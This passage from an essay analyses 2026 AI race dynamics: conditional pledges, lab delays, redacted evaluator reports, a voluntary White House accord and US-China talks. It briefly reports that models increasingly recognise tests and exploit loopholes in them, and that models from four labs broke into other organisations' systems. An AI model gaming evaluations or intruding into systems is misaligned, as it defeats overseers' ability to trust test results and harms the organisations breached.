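A player in a coordination game should be willing to make a conditional pledge, because it is safe to make and, if the others believe it, gives them a reason to join. But the more rivals who must join, the less likely it is that all of them will. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 80% likely to join, the chance that all four do is 41%. Tech Trenches calls it a pledge that "never has to be kept", because one of the rivals will never join. Anthropic began the delay in November without waiting for anyone, but it alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to end the delay.

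It is unclear whether competition caused these changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one lab weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow. Anthropic's prospectus gives this some support. It warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, which is close to the trade-off that Vinge assumed. But prospectuses list risks very broadly, and companies also rewrite policies because the first draft was vague, because they have learned more about their models, or because the government has lost interest in enforcing similar rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety and that its effects have to be established in each setting. That is difficult in Anthropic's case because there is no otherwise identical company without rivals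 whose policy could be compared.

Developers have also held back models despite competition. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both decisions count against the view that competition always prevents such delays. In the 2013 model, a team would make these choices if it had a comfortable lead or didn't much mind losing to its rivals.

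This kind of evidence is lopsided, however, because a company has good reason to announce that it delayed a release for more testing, but no reason to announce that it dropped a month of testing. Published delays therefore probably make the industry look more careful than it is. Release dates don't help much either, because a shorter testing period may reflect haste, better tools or a model that differs little from the last one.

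Testing can also become less informative even when developers do no less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a month of testing may reveal less than it used to. The report lists pressure to put speed ahead of risk management among several difficulties. It also notes that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Even a company that fully followed its framework might be accepting more risk than it realised.

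The accidents of 2026 are also hard to interpret. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into other organisations' systems. Google disclosed its incident about four months after it happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by an outside firm. Rushing could explain such mistakes, but so could inexperience, since all four companies were new to the problem.

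### A race to the top?

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He doesn't deny that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he thinks this kind of pressure is a powerful way to counteract it.

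OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, is the best recent example. It resembles the laboratory race in which people followed their rivals' last move, except that this move was a safe one. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was copying Anthropic, because both companies were responding to the same accident at OpenAI and could expect governments to demand something similar before long.

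Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that staying in front accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby draws others into both races at once, which is a bad trade if the standards at "the top" are still far too low. Whether the trade is good depends on how much slower the field would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can measure.

Competition has also limited what evaluators can tell the public. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before METR published a report in November 2026. They concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the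 material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. Critics were frustrated that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

Here, unusually, a company has named competition as its reason for restricting scrutiny. If the redacted pages would have helped other labs go faster, publishing them would have made the race more dangerous, so the reason isn't purely selfish. But an outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic removed to protect its methods and which, if any, it removed because they were embarrassing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, hidden progress makes an agreement harder to keep. An evaluator who sees everything but is allowed to publish only part of it solves some of that problem, provided that rivals trust the evaluator's word.

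### Agreements that forbid nothing

No government has banned the development of superintelligence, so the prohibition claim remains almost untested. The nearest thing to a ban in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for the controls due a month later.

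The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention how fast the companies may develop AI. Gan therefore expects it not to change the speed of the race. In his model, if audits made every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would also raise the share used for capability from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from serving customers. The model probably exaggerates this reaction, because its labs gain nothing from serving customers during the race, whereas real labs need the revenue. Still, it is plausible that labs would put more computing power into capability, and Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of risk compensation between moderate rivals.

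The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also focus on disclosure and risk management, and require developers to share some information about risks. Amodei now wants Congress to go further and limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. According to Tech Trenches, every frontier lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This limit would bind all American labs, which makes it close to the common rule in Gan's model, but it would not be a prohibition.

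President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. This suspicion had some basis, since Amodei's plan combines coordination with China and continued controls on exports to it. In a coordination game, a proposal that seems deceptive can make trust harder to build.

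In September, the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The hotline is more like the Cold War exchange of safety devices for nuclear weapons than a pact to stop racing. It is useful even to rivals who intend to race as hard as they can, because neither wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack.

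A proper test of Vinge's claim would be a binding limit in one country that lasted longer than that country's lead. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If that is right, and Chinese labs kept going at full speed, the United States would still be ahead after a three-month halt but not after a two-year one. But Chinese labs may be moving fast partly because they can learn from American models, and Mowshowitz doubts that they would push the frontier very far by themselves. If he is right, a long American ban would slow everyone down as well as change who wins, though the size of the slowdown could be learned only by trying it.
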